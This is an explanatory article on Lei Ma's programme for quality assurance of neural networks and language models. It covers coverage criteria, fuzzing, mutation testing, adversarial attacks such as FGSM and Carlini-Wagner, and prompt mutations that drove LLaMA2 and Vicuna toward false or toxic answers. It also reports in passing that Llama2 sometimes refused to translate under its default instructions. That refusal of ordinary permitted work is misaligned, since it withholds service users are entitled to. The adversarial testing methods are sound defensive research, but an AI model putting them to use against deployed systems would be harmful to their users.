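# Lei Ma's programme for trustworthy AI engineering and its influence on AI quality assurance

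## What does Lei Ma mean by treating AI as software that needs quality assurance?

Quality assurance is the planned work of gathering evidence, throughout a product's life, that it meets its requirements. For ordinary software this is an old and fairly settled practice in which engineers write down what a program must do, review the design, test the code, and retest it after every change. Lei Ma, a software engineering researcher, has argued since 2018 that AI systems are a kind of software and also need quality assurance throughout their lives. He thinks the existing methods must be adapted, because an AI model gets most of its behaviour from data, while much of what software engineers know about finding faults assumes that a person wrote the rules.

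Ma worked on testing conventional programs before he turned to AI. His profile at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) lists a win in an international software testing competition in 2015. According to the University of Tokyo, he joined Kyushu University in January 2019, moved to the University of Alberta as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in April 2021, and has been an associate professor of computer science at Tokyo since April 2023, with a part-time post at Alberta.

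### Written rules and learned rules

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, where an ordinary program depends on rules that somebody wrote by hand. It consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron output is

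y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is often just "keep the sum if it is positive, otherwise give zero". The outputs of one layer of neurons serve as inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer, for instance the probability that a patch of an image contains a person.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers, computes a number L that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes with w and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many times. The resulting weights, often millions of them, determine how the network responds to an input.

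A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's output is right. For a payroll program, it could be the official tax tables. A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring how much of a program's possible behaviour a set of tests has exercised. The most familiar one uses the share of lines of code that ran at least once, because tests cannot catch a bug in a line that never ran.

Both ideas are hard to apply to a neural network. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that a car brakes when an obstacle is within 20 metres. A tester can find that line of code and try 19 metres and 21, and if the car fails to brake at 19, an engineer can correct the line. A network that detects pedestrians has no such line. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and nearly every image runs all of it, so one photograph of an empty road can bring line coverage close to 100% without testing whether the network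 detects people. There is no ready-made oracle either, because nobody has a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so in practice a person looks at the picture and decides. When the network misses somebody, the cause could be a gap in the data, a wrong label, a poor choice of network or a bug in the training program.

*Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (2018), which Ma co-wrote, concludes that engineers cannot apply established quality assurance to learned programs unchanged. The organisers of a January 2019 workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference, went further, writing that code coverage, black-box testing and traditional debugging become "practically irrelevant" for machine learning. Their reasons were that such systems are nondeterministic, that developers mostly reuse well-made implementations of the algorithms, and that nobody understands well what a learned model's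 contents mean. Ma was betting that the purpose of the old tools still applies but that somebody has to find new things to measure. His group tried to do so in 2018 with DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria based on neuron outputs instead of lines of code.

### The discipline and its literature

Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. In the 2018 paper, Ma and his co-authors called the discipline they wanted "secure deep learning engineering". Their companion website, the *SDLE Paper Repository*, defines it as an interdisciplinary direction that draws on AI, software engineering and security to construct deep learning applications systematically, from theoretical foundations to security guarantees. The word "secure" is a little misleading, because the discipline covers failures that involve no attacker, such as a detector failing in fog, as well as defence against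 attacks.

The paper is based on 223 works: 86 on security and privacy, 65 on interpretability (the effort to understand what a network computes), 53 on testing and verification, and 19 on datasets. The paper's text gives 17 for the last group, but only 19 fits the total and the repository. These counts show what researchers were working on, but not whether any of it works. Security and privacy had drawn about 60% more papers than testing and verification, and requirements, deployment and maintenance had no headings of their own. Ma and his co-authors called the field "still in its infancy", which seems fair given these numbers.

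### A pedestrian detector through seven stages

The 2018 paper divides the life of a deep learning program into seven stages: requirements, data and labels, design of the network and its training program, training, testing and verification, deployment, and maintenance. Every stage needs quality assurance, because a fault that enters early is hard to recognise later. For example, a company building a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car would need quality assurance from requirements through maintenance.

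Problems can start with the requirements, before anyone has collected data. A conventional requirement is a rule, but the requirement for a learned program is usually an expected rate of correct predictions. "Detect 99% of pedestrians" doesn't specify which pedestrians, at what distance, in what weather, or how many false alarms the driver must tolerate, and a team could meet it with a detector that regularly misses people in wheelchairs. Quality assurance therefore includes checking that the requirement is stated for each condition in a form that a test could refute, and that it covers things accuracy leaves out, such as answering within 50 milliseconds.

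The next things to check are the data and the labels. They determine much of the system's behaviour, as source code does in an ordinary program, so a defect in the data becomes a defect in the product. If the company films mostly on sunny afternoons, the detector will learn little about night-time scenes. If the people labelling the images draw boxes around adults but skip children half hidden behind parked cars, training will reward the network for skipping them too. An attacker could also deliberately add bad examples. The company needs to compare its data with the conditions named in the requirements, have a second person label a sample, and investigate any disagreements.

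Some of the old methods still work when the engineers design the network and write the training program, which is ordinary code. For example, the program might shrink every image to save memory but not the boxes that mark the pedestrians. Nothing crashes, but the detector performs worse than it should, and the team may spend weeks blaming the data. Code review and small tests of each function can catch this kind of bug. The engineers also depend on a framework, a ready-made library of deep learning code, and a bug in the framework can affect every model they build with it. The choice of network needs a separate review, since a network that is too small may never detect a distant pedestrian.

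A training run can go wrong even when the code is good. The network may fit the training images so closely that it does badly on new ones. It may also depend on a shortcut. If most pedestrians in the data stand on zebra crossings, the network may rely more on the stripes than on the person. Two runs on the same data can also give different detectors, because training usually starts from random weights. At this stage, the engineers track the error on images they have held back from training. They also record the version of the data, the settings and the random starting point so that a colleague can repeat the run. They often have to go back and change the design or the data several times.

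AI researchers and software engineers mean different things by "testing", and the difference is very important to Ma's argument. An AI researcher typically runs the finished network on a prepared set of images and reports its accuracy. A software engineer looks for failures. For the pedestrian detector, this means trying rain, glare, dirt on the lens and odd postures, as well as adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. The engineer also measures speed and memory use. Verification goes further and tries to prove a property for every input in some range, for instance that no change in brightness up to a given amount makes the detector miss a pedestrian it had detected. Such proofs require a great deal of computation as networks grow, which is one reason engineers rely mostly on testing.

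The detector that passes these tests often differs slightly from the one that goes into the car. To fit a small chip, engineers may round the weights to fewer digits or convert the model from one framework to another. A pedestrian who scored 0.52 against a threshold of 0.50 may now score 0.49, so the car no longer detects her. Engineers can check for such changes by testing again on the device itself and running both versions on the same images to look for disagreements. Software engineers call this comparison differential testing. It needs no labels, since a disagreement is suspicious whichever version is right. Differential testing was the subject of the first grant as principal investigator listed in *MA LEI 馬 雷*, Ma's record in the Japanese grant database of the National Institute of Informatics. The grant ran from 2019 to 2020 and concerned the large-scale deployment of deep learning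 systems.

Street conditions change after the detector is released, for example when electric scooters appear or the company starts selling in a country with heavy snow. Engineers maintain conventional software mostly by editing code, but they update the detector by collecting new images and training it further. This training can improve detection of scooter riders while making detection of children on foot worse. The company therefore has to watch for failures in use and rerun all its tests after each update, including those for old failures. Ma's group has also worked on model repair, which means changing a trained model to correct identified errors while keeping its other behaviour.

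### Why a high test score is not enough

Imagine that the company tests its detector on 10,000 pedestrians and it finds 9,900 of them, a score of 99%. Only 100 of the 10,000 were out at night in the rain, and the detector found 40 of those. The overall score is a weighted average,

score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … ,

where each p is the share of the test set that falls under some condition and each a is the score under that condition. Rainy nights carry a weight of 0.01, so a 40% success rate there hardly shows. Now sell the car in a city where rainy nights make up a fifth of all encounters. The expected score falls to about 88%, and the detector has not changed at all.

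The average score can also hide failures on cases that are missing from the test images. Companies usually set aside part of one collection for testing and train on the rest, so the test images have the same gaps as the training images. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, failures with them cannot lower the score. A correct answer on one photograph is also weak evidence that the system would be right about the same scene in slightly different lighting.

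*Lei Ma*, a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, describes his research as covering AI models "at the unit level" and AI systems "at the whole system level". Both levels matter because a score for a car's pedestrian detector alone doesn't measure how the rest of the car handles its detections. A correct detection doesn't help the pedestrian if it reaches the brakes half a second late. But missing somebody in a single frame may do no harm if the car's software tracks people from one frame to the next.

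A machine learning researcher could fairly reply that most of this calls for better test sets, with more rainy nights, more wheelchair users and separate results for each condition. Such work could provide a good part of what Ma wants at the testing stage, but somebody has to decide which conditions belong in the test set, and that is a decision about requirements. The software view also seems most exposed to measurement problems of its own here, because quality assurance yields evidence that a product meets its requirements, and nobody can list all the requirements for a detector on open roads. The company's detector could pass every check at all seven stages and still encounter a situation that the requirements don't cover.

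### Later versions of the programme

The argument stayed the same over the following years, but its name and what it was applied to changed. Liu, Ma and Zhao (2019) presented it in *Secure Deep Learning Engineering: A Road Towards Quality Assurance of Intelligent Systems* at a conference on formal methods, the branch of software engineering that uses mathematics to specify and prove what programs do.

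Ma's research group, the Momentum Lab, later dropped the word "secure" and called for a new field, "Machine Learning System Engineering". In *Research*, the group holds that foundational research from the AI community will not be enough for trustworthy intelligent software, and that software engineering, control engineering and other fields must contribute. Amii uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean applying the principles and methods of software engineering to design better machine learning techniques. The lab's version is more ambitious, but it is a statement of belief that the methods still have to support.

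Those methods are meant to form a practical toolkit. *University of Tokyo*, a page from the community around the Autoware self-driving software project, describes Ma's aim as a systematic methodology with "toolchains" for testing, analysis and repair. The applications range from autonomous driving and robotics to power systems. CIFAR's list of his topics resembles the steps of a repair: assess quality, detect a problem, locate it, find the root cause and fix it.

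The programme's newest subject is language models. CiNii Research lists grant 24K02920 as *大規模言語モデルのための品質保証技術に関する研究* (roughly, "Research on quality assurance techniques for large language models"). The University of Tokyo holds the grant, worth 18.33 million yen, from April 2024 to March 2027, and NII names Ma as its principal investigator. The abstract repeats the 2018 argument for language models, saying that companies are adopting them quickly, that work on the quality and reliability of such software is at a very early stage, and that ways to assure it are urgently needed. The outputs so far, listed in NII's *馬 雷 MA LEI*, the Japanese version of the record, include LUNA, a framework for analysing language models, and PrivAuditor, a benchmark for data protection problems when developers adapt them. They also include a study outside the scope of the grant's title, on how well object detectors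 cope with real-world image corruption.

The seven stages are harder to apply to a language model than to a pedestrian detector. A company that builds a product on a language model often had no part in collecting the training data or training the model, so it can check those stages only from outside. Requirements are harder to write for a program that will answer almost any question. The oracle is also harder to define, because a question can have many acceptable answers, and an accurate answer can still be the wrong thing to tell a particular person.

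Ma is also working on "Trustworthy Assurance of AI Systems in the LLM Era", his theme as a co-investigator in a larger project that Manabu Tsukada leads at the University of Tokyo with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Tsukada Laboratory's *多様な移動体と人間を繋ぐ進化型コミュニケーション基盤* describes the larger project as a communication platform linking vehicles and people, with language models and virtual-reality simulation among its technologies. Another co-investigator, Takeo Igarashi, is studying how language models could let a car and a pedestrian communicate in both directions. For a system like that, engineers would need evidence about what the car tells the pedestrian as well as whether it detects her.

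## How do the group's coverage criteria work, and do they measure the quality of tests?

DeepGauge was Ma's attempt to give neural networks something like line coverage. A tester runs a set of inputs, records the output of every neuron, and calculates how much of each neuron's range the inputs have reached. The calculation is simple enough for large networks. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether higher coverage means better tests. The evidence so far suggests that coverage reflects how varied the inputs are, but is a very weak predictor of how many faults they will expose.

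### Five ways to measure coverage

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) runs the training data through the trained network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, lowₙ and highₙ. The range between these values is the neuron's main working region, and anything outside it is a corner case. The criteria cover both because faults can occur in either.

The first criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), divides the range from lowₙ to highₙ into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches. For a network with |N| neurons,

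KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) deals with the corner cases. Let U be the number of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the number that some test pushes below lowₙ. Each neuron has two corner regions, so

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|).

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the high side:

SNAC = U / |N|.

In an example with one neuron, whose output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, setting k = 4 divides that range into four equal sections. Four tests give outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3. Multisection coverage is 50%, because 0.1 and 0.2 both fall in the first section, 0.6 falls in the third, and the other two are not reached. The output of 1.3 is above the training maximum and no output is below the minimum, so the tests reach one of the two boundary regions and boundary coverage is also 50%.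 Strong activation coverage is 100%, because the only neuron exceeded its maximum. All three figures are calculated without checking whether the network answered correctly.

The remaining two criteria compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. For top-k neuron patterns, the tester records the k most active neurons in every layer for each test, then counts the different combinations, which gives a number instead of a percentage.

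### The 2018 experiment

The group tried the criteria on five trained networks. Three small ones (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) have 52 to 268 neurons and recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The other two, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, have about 16,000 and 94,000 neurons and sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

Ma and his co-authors measured the coverage of ordinary test images, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and measured again. They used four attack methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel of an image x a small step ε in the direction that raises the network's error L:

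x* = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) raises the score of a chosen wrong answer while lowering the others. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for a very small change that fools the network. The group could not get JSMA to run on the two ImageNet networks.

| Criterion | LeNet-4, test images | With JSMA examples | ResNet-50, test images | With BIM examples |
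|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-section coverage | 39.7% | 52.3% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

Boundary coverage on ResNet-50 rose to 2.8 times its original value, an increase of 180%, though Ma and colleagues report it as 280%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a higher chance of detecting a network's defects.

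The results don't support that conclusion very well. The experiment showed that inputs designed to fool the network raise coverage, but a tester needs to know whether choosing inputs because they raise coverage will turn up more failures.

The larger number of tests could also explain much of the increase. The digit experiment compared 10,000 images with 20,000, and extra images will usually reach some new sections even if they are harmless. The ImageNet sample had 5,000 images, which can reach at most half of any neuron's 10,000 sections, and doubling the sample removes that limit. On ResNet-50, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns and 10,000 images produced 9,998, so the pattern count nearly equalled the number of images. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. Ma and his co-authors warned that raising coverage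 need not reveal new defects.

### Searching for tests and planting faults

Coverage is more useful if a tool can act on it. DeepHunter, which Xiaofei Xie, Ma and others published in 2019, uses coverage to search for failures. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many altered inputs and checks which ones cause failures.

Suppose DeepHunter starts with a queue of digit images that the network classifies correctly, including a 7. It takes the 7 and alters it slightly. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists nine kinds of alteration: contrast, brightness, changes to some pixels, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation and blurring. A slightly rotated 7 is still a 7, so the original label can serve as the test oracle. If the network now classifies the image as something else, the tool saves it as a failure. If the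 network still classifies it as a 7 but the image has increased coverage, for example by taking some neuron into a new section, the tool adds it to the queue for further alteration. It discards all other images and repeats these steps until it runs out of time or inputs.

DeepMutation, which the group published in 2018, measures the quality of tests. It adapts an old software engineering technique in which engineers break a program on purpose to see whether their tests detect the fault. The faults can go into the data (some wrong labels, say), the training program (a missing layer) or the finished model (a few disturbed weights). Only the first two require retraining the network. Each faulty version is called a mutant, and a test exposes it if the original network gets the test right and the mutant gets it wrong. In the simplest form of the score, a test set that exposes 60 out of 100 mutants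 gets 60%, and the other 40 give engineers an idea of what their tests are missing.

A mutation score depends on the network's answers, so it measures fault finding more directly than coverage does. But the planted faults may not resemble real ones, and retraining a network can change some of its answers even without a planted fault.

### Does raising coverage find more faults?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made an early case against the criteria in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. (This is Xiaoxing Ma of Nanjing University, not Lei Ma.) They found that if one divides neuron outputs finely, adversarial examples occur throughout the resulting space, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. A search built to fool the network will therefore find failures almost anywhere it looks. They concluded that the successes reported for high-coverage testing probably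 came from the adversarial search rather than the coverage. Their short paper, which they called a preliminary exploration, identified the main weakness of the 2018 experiment.

The next year, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately raised coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) to see how the tests changed. They modified CW and another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), by adding a term that rewards more even activity across a layer, so that quiet neurons become active. They varied the term's strength and other settings on eight networks to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and coverage threshold, they then calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network. Only 2 correlations were strongly positive, and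 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural-looking images.

This looks more like the absence of a link than proof that coverage does harm, because most of the correlations were weak. Harel-Canada and colleagues also gave the attack a second goal, raising coverage, by adding an extra term. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average with that term switched off and 35% of the time at its highest setting, so some of the negative results may come from the way they raised coverage. They warned against making coverage the objective when generating tests, but did not call it useless.

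They also measured neuron coverage, an older criterion from the 2017 testing tool DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons whose output, rescaled within the layer to run from 0 to 1, exceeds a fixed threshold for at least one test. Ma's group had criticised it in 2018 because a single threshold does not suit neurons with very different ranges, and because the rescaling changes with each image. In their experiment, adding adversarial examples barely changed neuron coverage. The 2020 result therefore counts against a measure the group had already criticised, and it can't settle how the five newer criteria would have done. It still weakens the general idea that exercising more of a network makes for better tests, which DeepGauge also depends on.

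Yang and colleagues examined the newer criteria in a replication of a 2020 study by Yan and others. They used DeepHunter to alter training images and kept the ones that the network got wrong. They then retrained networks separately on the failures that raised coverage and those that did not, and compared the results on 11 measures related to robustness. They found no significant difference on any measure, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Coverage did not help to identify the most useful failures for retraining. This does not show whether coverage helps to find failures in the first place, and a non-significant result does not prove that the two groups were equally useful.

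The same study found that FGSM and PGD produced failures at a higher rate than DeepHunter, but the failures were different. Retraining a network on FGSM and PGD examples did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images tended to fall. This was true even when the researchers limited DeepHunter to changes in pixels, noise, brightness and contrast, so its rotations and blurs do not fully explain the difference. These results are a decent argument for running DeepHunter alongside the attacks, but a weaker one for coverage, because random alterations of the same kinds might have found the same failures.

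The value of code coverage was already in dispute for ordinary software when Ma borrowed the measure, so the analogy does not support the criteria either. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that code coverage may not track defect detection in conventional programs.

### Newer criteria and language models

Ma and his collaborators responded in part by paying more attention to which inputs are fair tests. In *Cats Are Not Fish* (2020), David Berend, Xie, Ma and others argued that testers should check whether generated inputs belong to the kind of data the network was built to handle. A program that sorts cats from dogs has no correct answer for a fish, so misclassifying a fish is a different kind of error from mistaking a cat for a dog. Boundary coverage is especially prone to this problem because it rewards inputs that push neurons outside the range seen in training.

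Neuron Path Coverage, which Xie, Ma and others published in 2022, is closer to how testers follow the flow of an ordinary program. It works back from the network's answer to find the neurons that contributed most to it. These neurons form a path through the layers, and a good test set should exercise many different paths. Unlike criteria based on raw neuron outputs, this ties coverage to how the network reached its decisions, but it requires an extra calculation through the layers for each input.

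Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, a team that also included Ma, adapted coverage to language models. These models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each neuron has a new output at every step. LeCov has nine criteria:

- Four summarise the outputs of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate the words of a text to one another. They divide the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of these outputs into sections.
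- Three count neurons that exceed a threshold at least once during an answer, that do so repeatedly, or that rank among the most active in their layer.
- Two divide measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token into sections.

The researchers ran a search much like DeepHunter's, altering prompts and keeping those that raised coverage. On average, 76% of the tests on LLaMA2-7B triggered a false or toxic answer, against 57% for the comparison methods. On Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49% and 43%. One of the comparison methods kept prompts at random instead of by coverage, a control that the 2018 experiment lacked. On one set of questions for LLaMA2-7B, random selection reached 60% and the best LeCov criterion reached 86%.

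This is some of the better evidence for coverage, but the alterations included deleting words and swapping their positions. Either can change a question's meaning, so an answer that another model marks as false may not be a mistake. A search that favours unusual internal activity might also favour garbled prompts.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, excluded word swaps for this reason. Ma also co-authored this study, and its results are much less favourable to his earlier work. The team tested seven criteria, including three from DeepGauge, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that changed the model's answer and one that did not. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left a model's judgement of two questions unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne"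 reversed it.

Harmless noise and successful attacks raised coverage by nearly the same amount. On encoder models such as BERT, noise raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and attacks raised it by 19.8. Across all the criteria, attacks added only about 0.3 points more than noise. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect may be real, but it is far too small for a tester to use it to identify which inputs expose errors. If the same holds for image networks, most of the increase that Ma's group reported in 2018 came from adding new inputs of any kind.

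Coverage worked better as a guide for a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, random alteration produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts. Guidance from DeepXplore's neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Boundary coverage produced 1,815, strong activation coverage 1,801, and all three together 2,045, which is 29% more than random alteration. The combined search took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and more than two hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues give no running time for random alteration, so it might have found as many failures given the same time. The method also needs access to a model's neurons, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

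The team found that coverage tracked the variety of a test set fairly well. Ranking test sets by coverage gave the expected order for the spread of inputs in 44 of 56 cases, and for the balance between categories in 30 of 33. A tester could use coverage to choose a varied sample when labelling every input would cost too much.

### Coverage that falls as tests are added

The exceptions in the study of language models came mostly from Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and others, a separate group, proposed in 2023. They objected that thresholds and sections throw away information about a neuron's exact output. For a layer with m neurons, they used

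NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) measures how far the outputs of neurons i and j vary together across the tests, and cov(i, i) is the variance of a single neuron. Adding up the layers gives the figure for the network.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the variance. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan's group had dealt with this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Starting with ±5 and adding ±10 gives 62.5, while starting with ±10 gives 100. When Kim's team shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was as much as 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to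 stop.

Criteria based on thresholds or sections avoid the problem by design. Once a test reaches a section, that section stays covered, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. In this respect the DeepGauge criteria are better than their more sophisticated successor.

This formal strength has little to do with finding faults. In the earlier example of a neuron with a range from 0 to 1, adding a thousand tests with outputs between 0.1 and 0.2 leaves multisection coverage at 50%, as it should, but coverage would be the same whether all of the new tests exposed faults or none did. Kim and colleagues point out that a small set of edge cases may expose many faults and still have low coverage.

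Results from Kim's team also cast doubt on how researchers have tested whether coverage tracks variety. Yuan's group, and later Ren's, assumed that a set made of many slightly altered copies of a few inputs must be less varied than the original set. But Kim's team found that 100 well-chosen images and their noisy copies could keep most of the variety of a full test set, at least by one measure of neuron activity. The evidence that coverage tracks variety therefore depends partly on how researchers define variety.

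Kim's team would rather judge the criteria by the faults that tests expose, including planted faults of the kind DeepMutation uses. In a small trial with 101 mutants of an image classifier, the ordinary test set exposed 44, and a set of altered images that the original network still classified the same way exposed 46. Real faults would make a better standard, but researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of them.

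## How does the group analyse and repair models, including language models?

A coverage score describes a whole set of tests, but an engineer also wants to know whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong, and how to change the model if it is. Ma's group has worked on both problems. Its detectors pick out bad answers better than chance, but not reliably enough to depend on alone. Its repairs raised average accuracy in most of the published experiments and lowered it in a few.

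### From recurrent networks to language models

The group first analysed recurrent networks, which process a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, one piece at a time. After each piece, the network updates its internal state, a long list of numbers that affects how it handles the next piece. A trained network passes through too many states for anyone to study one by one. State abstraction clusters similar states so that engineers can follow how the network moves between clusters.

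*DeepCruiser* (2018) describes an early version. It uses principal component analysis to keep only the few directions in which the recorded states differ most, then groups the simplified states and records the moves between groups. Engineers can choose a smaller model or a more precise one. *DeepStellar* (2019), by Ma and others, estimates the probability of each move. Their *MARBLE* (2020) uses the same kind of model to measure how robust a recurrent network is. *DeepSeer* (2023) builds the idea into an interactive tool that helps people understand and debug a network.

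The probability of moving from group A to group B is

P(A → B) = moves from A to B / all moves out of A.

If A was followed by B in 8 of 10 recorded runs and by C in the other 2, the probabilities of moving from A to B and from A to C are 0.8 and 0.2. A new run that goes from A to C is a little unusual. If its next two moves have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the average over the three moves is only 0.2, and an engineer has a reason to look at the run.

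### How LUNA analyses a language model

*LUNA* (2023), by Song, Xie, Ma and colleagues, applied this to language models. It records the outputs of the model's layers for every token. Llama-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, which makes 131,072 numbers per token. PCA reduces these to between 3 and 2,048.

LUNA then groups the states, using either a grid or clustering. A grid with 15 intervals in each of five directions has 15⁵ = 759,375 boxes, many of which may be empty. Clustering forms 200 to 600 groups, only where states occur. LUNA then counts the moves and calculates their probabilities as above. Song and colleagues also tried a more complicated model with a second layer of hidden states, but the five best settings for every task used the simpler model.

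LUNA then gives each group of states a quality value. To detect false answers, it needs examples that a test or another language model has already marked as true or false. It gives every state in an answer that answer's mark and averages the marks within each group, so a group that occurs mostly in false answers gets a low value. A new answer's score is the average value of the groups it passes through. In one example, a model falsely answered that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scored 0.04, and the group it reached at the word "denser" had a value of 0.01.

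LUNA needs no such marks to detect unusual or adversarial inputs, because it uses the probabilities of the moves. An ordinary sentence scored 0.78 on average, and one rewritten in Shakespearean style scored 0.34.

Averaging can hide a single wrong word in a long answer, because one suspicious move hardly changes the score. LUNA also learns from labels for whole answers, so it treats the correct words in a false answer as false too.

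### Where LUNA worked and where it failed

Song and colleagues tried 180 settings on three models. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The third column below shows how many settings produced a statistically significant difference between normal and abnormal cases.

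| Task | Model | Settings with a difference | Mean AUC of those settings | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sentences in an unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
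| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Wrong code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bad code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bad code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The best results look useful, but an engineer who picked a setting at random would usually do much worse. The means exclude every setting that showed no significant difference, including at least two thirds of those on TruthfulQA. The weakest result, a mean of 0.55 on Alpaca-7b with unusual sentences, is close to guessing. The best figure, 0.90, comes from only 164 programming problems.

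Song and colleagues suggest choosing a setting with other measures, such as how closely a group's average quality matches that of its members. This approach selected a top setting on all four coding tasks. But they chose those measures because they tracked AUC on the same tasks, so the approach may work less well on a new task.

### Does uncertainty predict errors?

Like the coverage criteria, LUNA needs a model's internal states, so it doesn't work on closed models. Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, again with Ma, asked how far an engineer can get with only the model's outputs and the probabilities of its tokens. They compared 12 measures of uncertainty:

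- Four use a single answer and look at how unlikely its tokens were, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives.
- Two ask the model the same question five more times, with some randomness, and measure how much the answers differ.
- Six replace one token in the answer with a likely alternative, let the model continue from there, and measure how much the text changes.

One of the measures based on repeated answers, called VRO, is just the average distance from the original answer. With T new answers,

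VRO = (1/T) × Σᵢ distance(answer i, original answer).

If five new answers are at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, VRO is 0.2.

The team tested eight general models on two question-answering tasks, summarisation and translation. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, then calculated the correlation between uncertainty and quality. A good measure would have a correlation near −1, because quality should fall as uncertainty rises. Measures based on repeated answers did best in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and task, those based on changed tokens in 10, and those based on single answers in one. But 18 of those 21 correlations had a magnitude below 0.6. The strongest was −0.769, for Gemma2 on translation. For GPT-4o, the two measures based on repeated answers reached −0.558 on translation but were no stronger than −0.224 on either question-answering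 task.

The prompt made a large difference. Llama2's standard instructions tell it to be helpful, respectful and honest. With these instructions, it sometimes thanked the user, refused to translate, or translated the example in the prompt instead of the new sentence. When Huang and colleagues removed them, the best correlation on translation went from −0.190 to −0.746. Engineers therefore can't assume that a measure will still work after somebody edits the prompt.

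Uncertainty estimates also miss mistakes that a model makes confidently. Asked to summarise a news article written in the first person, Gemma2 repeated sentences in the style of the article instead. It did so almost every time, so its uncertainty was low. The opposite happened when GPT-3.5 summarised a story about a fire in a park. All five of its summaries included the important facts, but they added different details, which made a reliable answer look uncertain.

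On code, where tests can decide whether a program is right, methods based on repeated answers again detected errors best overall. The highest AUC, 0.909, came from using the least likely token to detect GPT-4o mini's errors on HumanEval. But the team reports sampling only 40 HumanEval problems, and the same measure reached 0.579 on MBPP. GPT-3.5's errors were the hardest to detect, with best scores of 0.667 and 0.628 on the two benchmarks. About 40% of its wrong MBPP programs passed at least one test, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, so its mistakes were often subtler.

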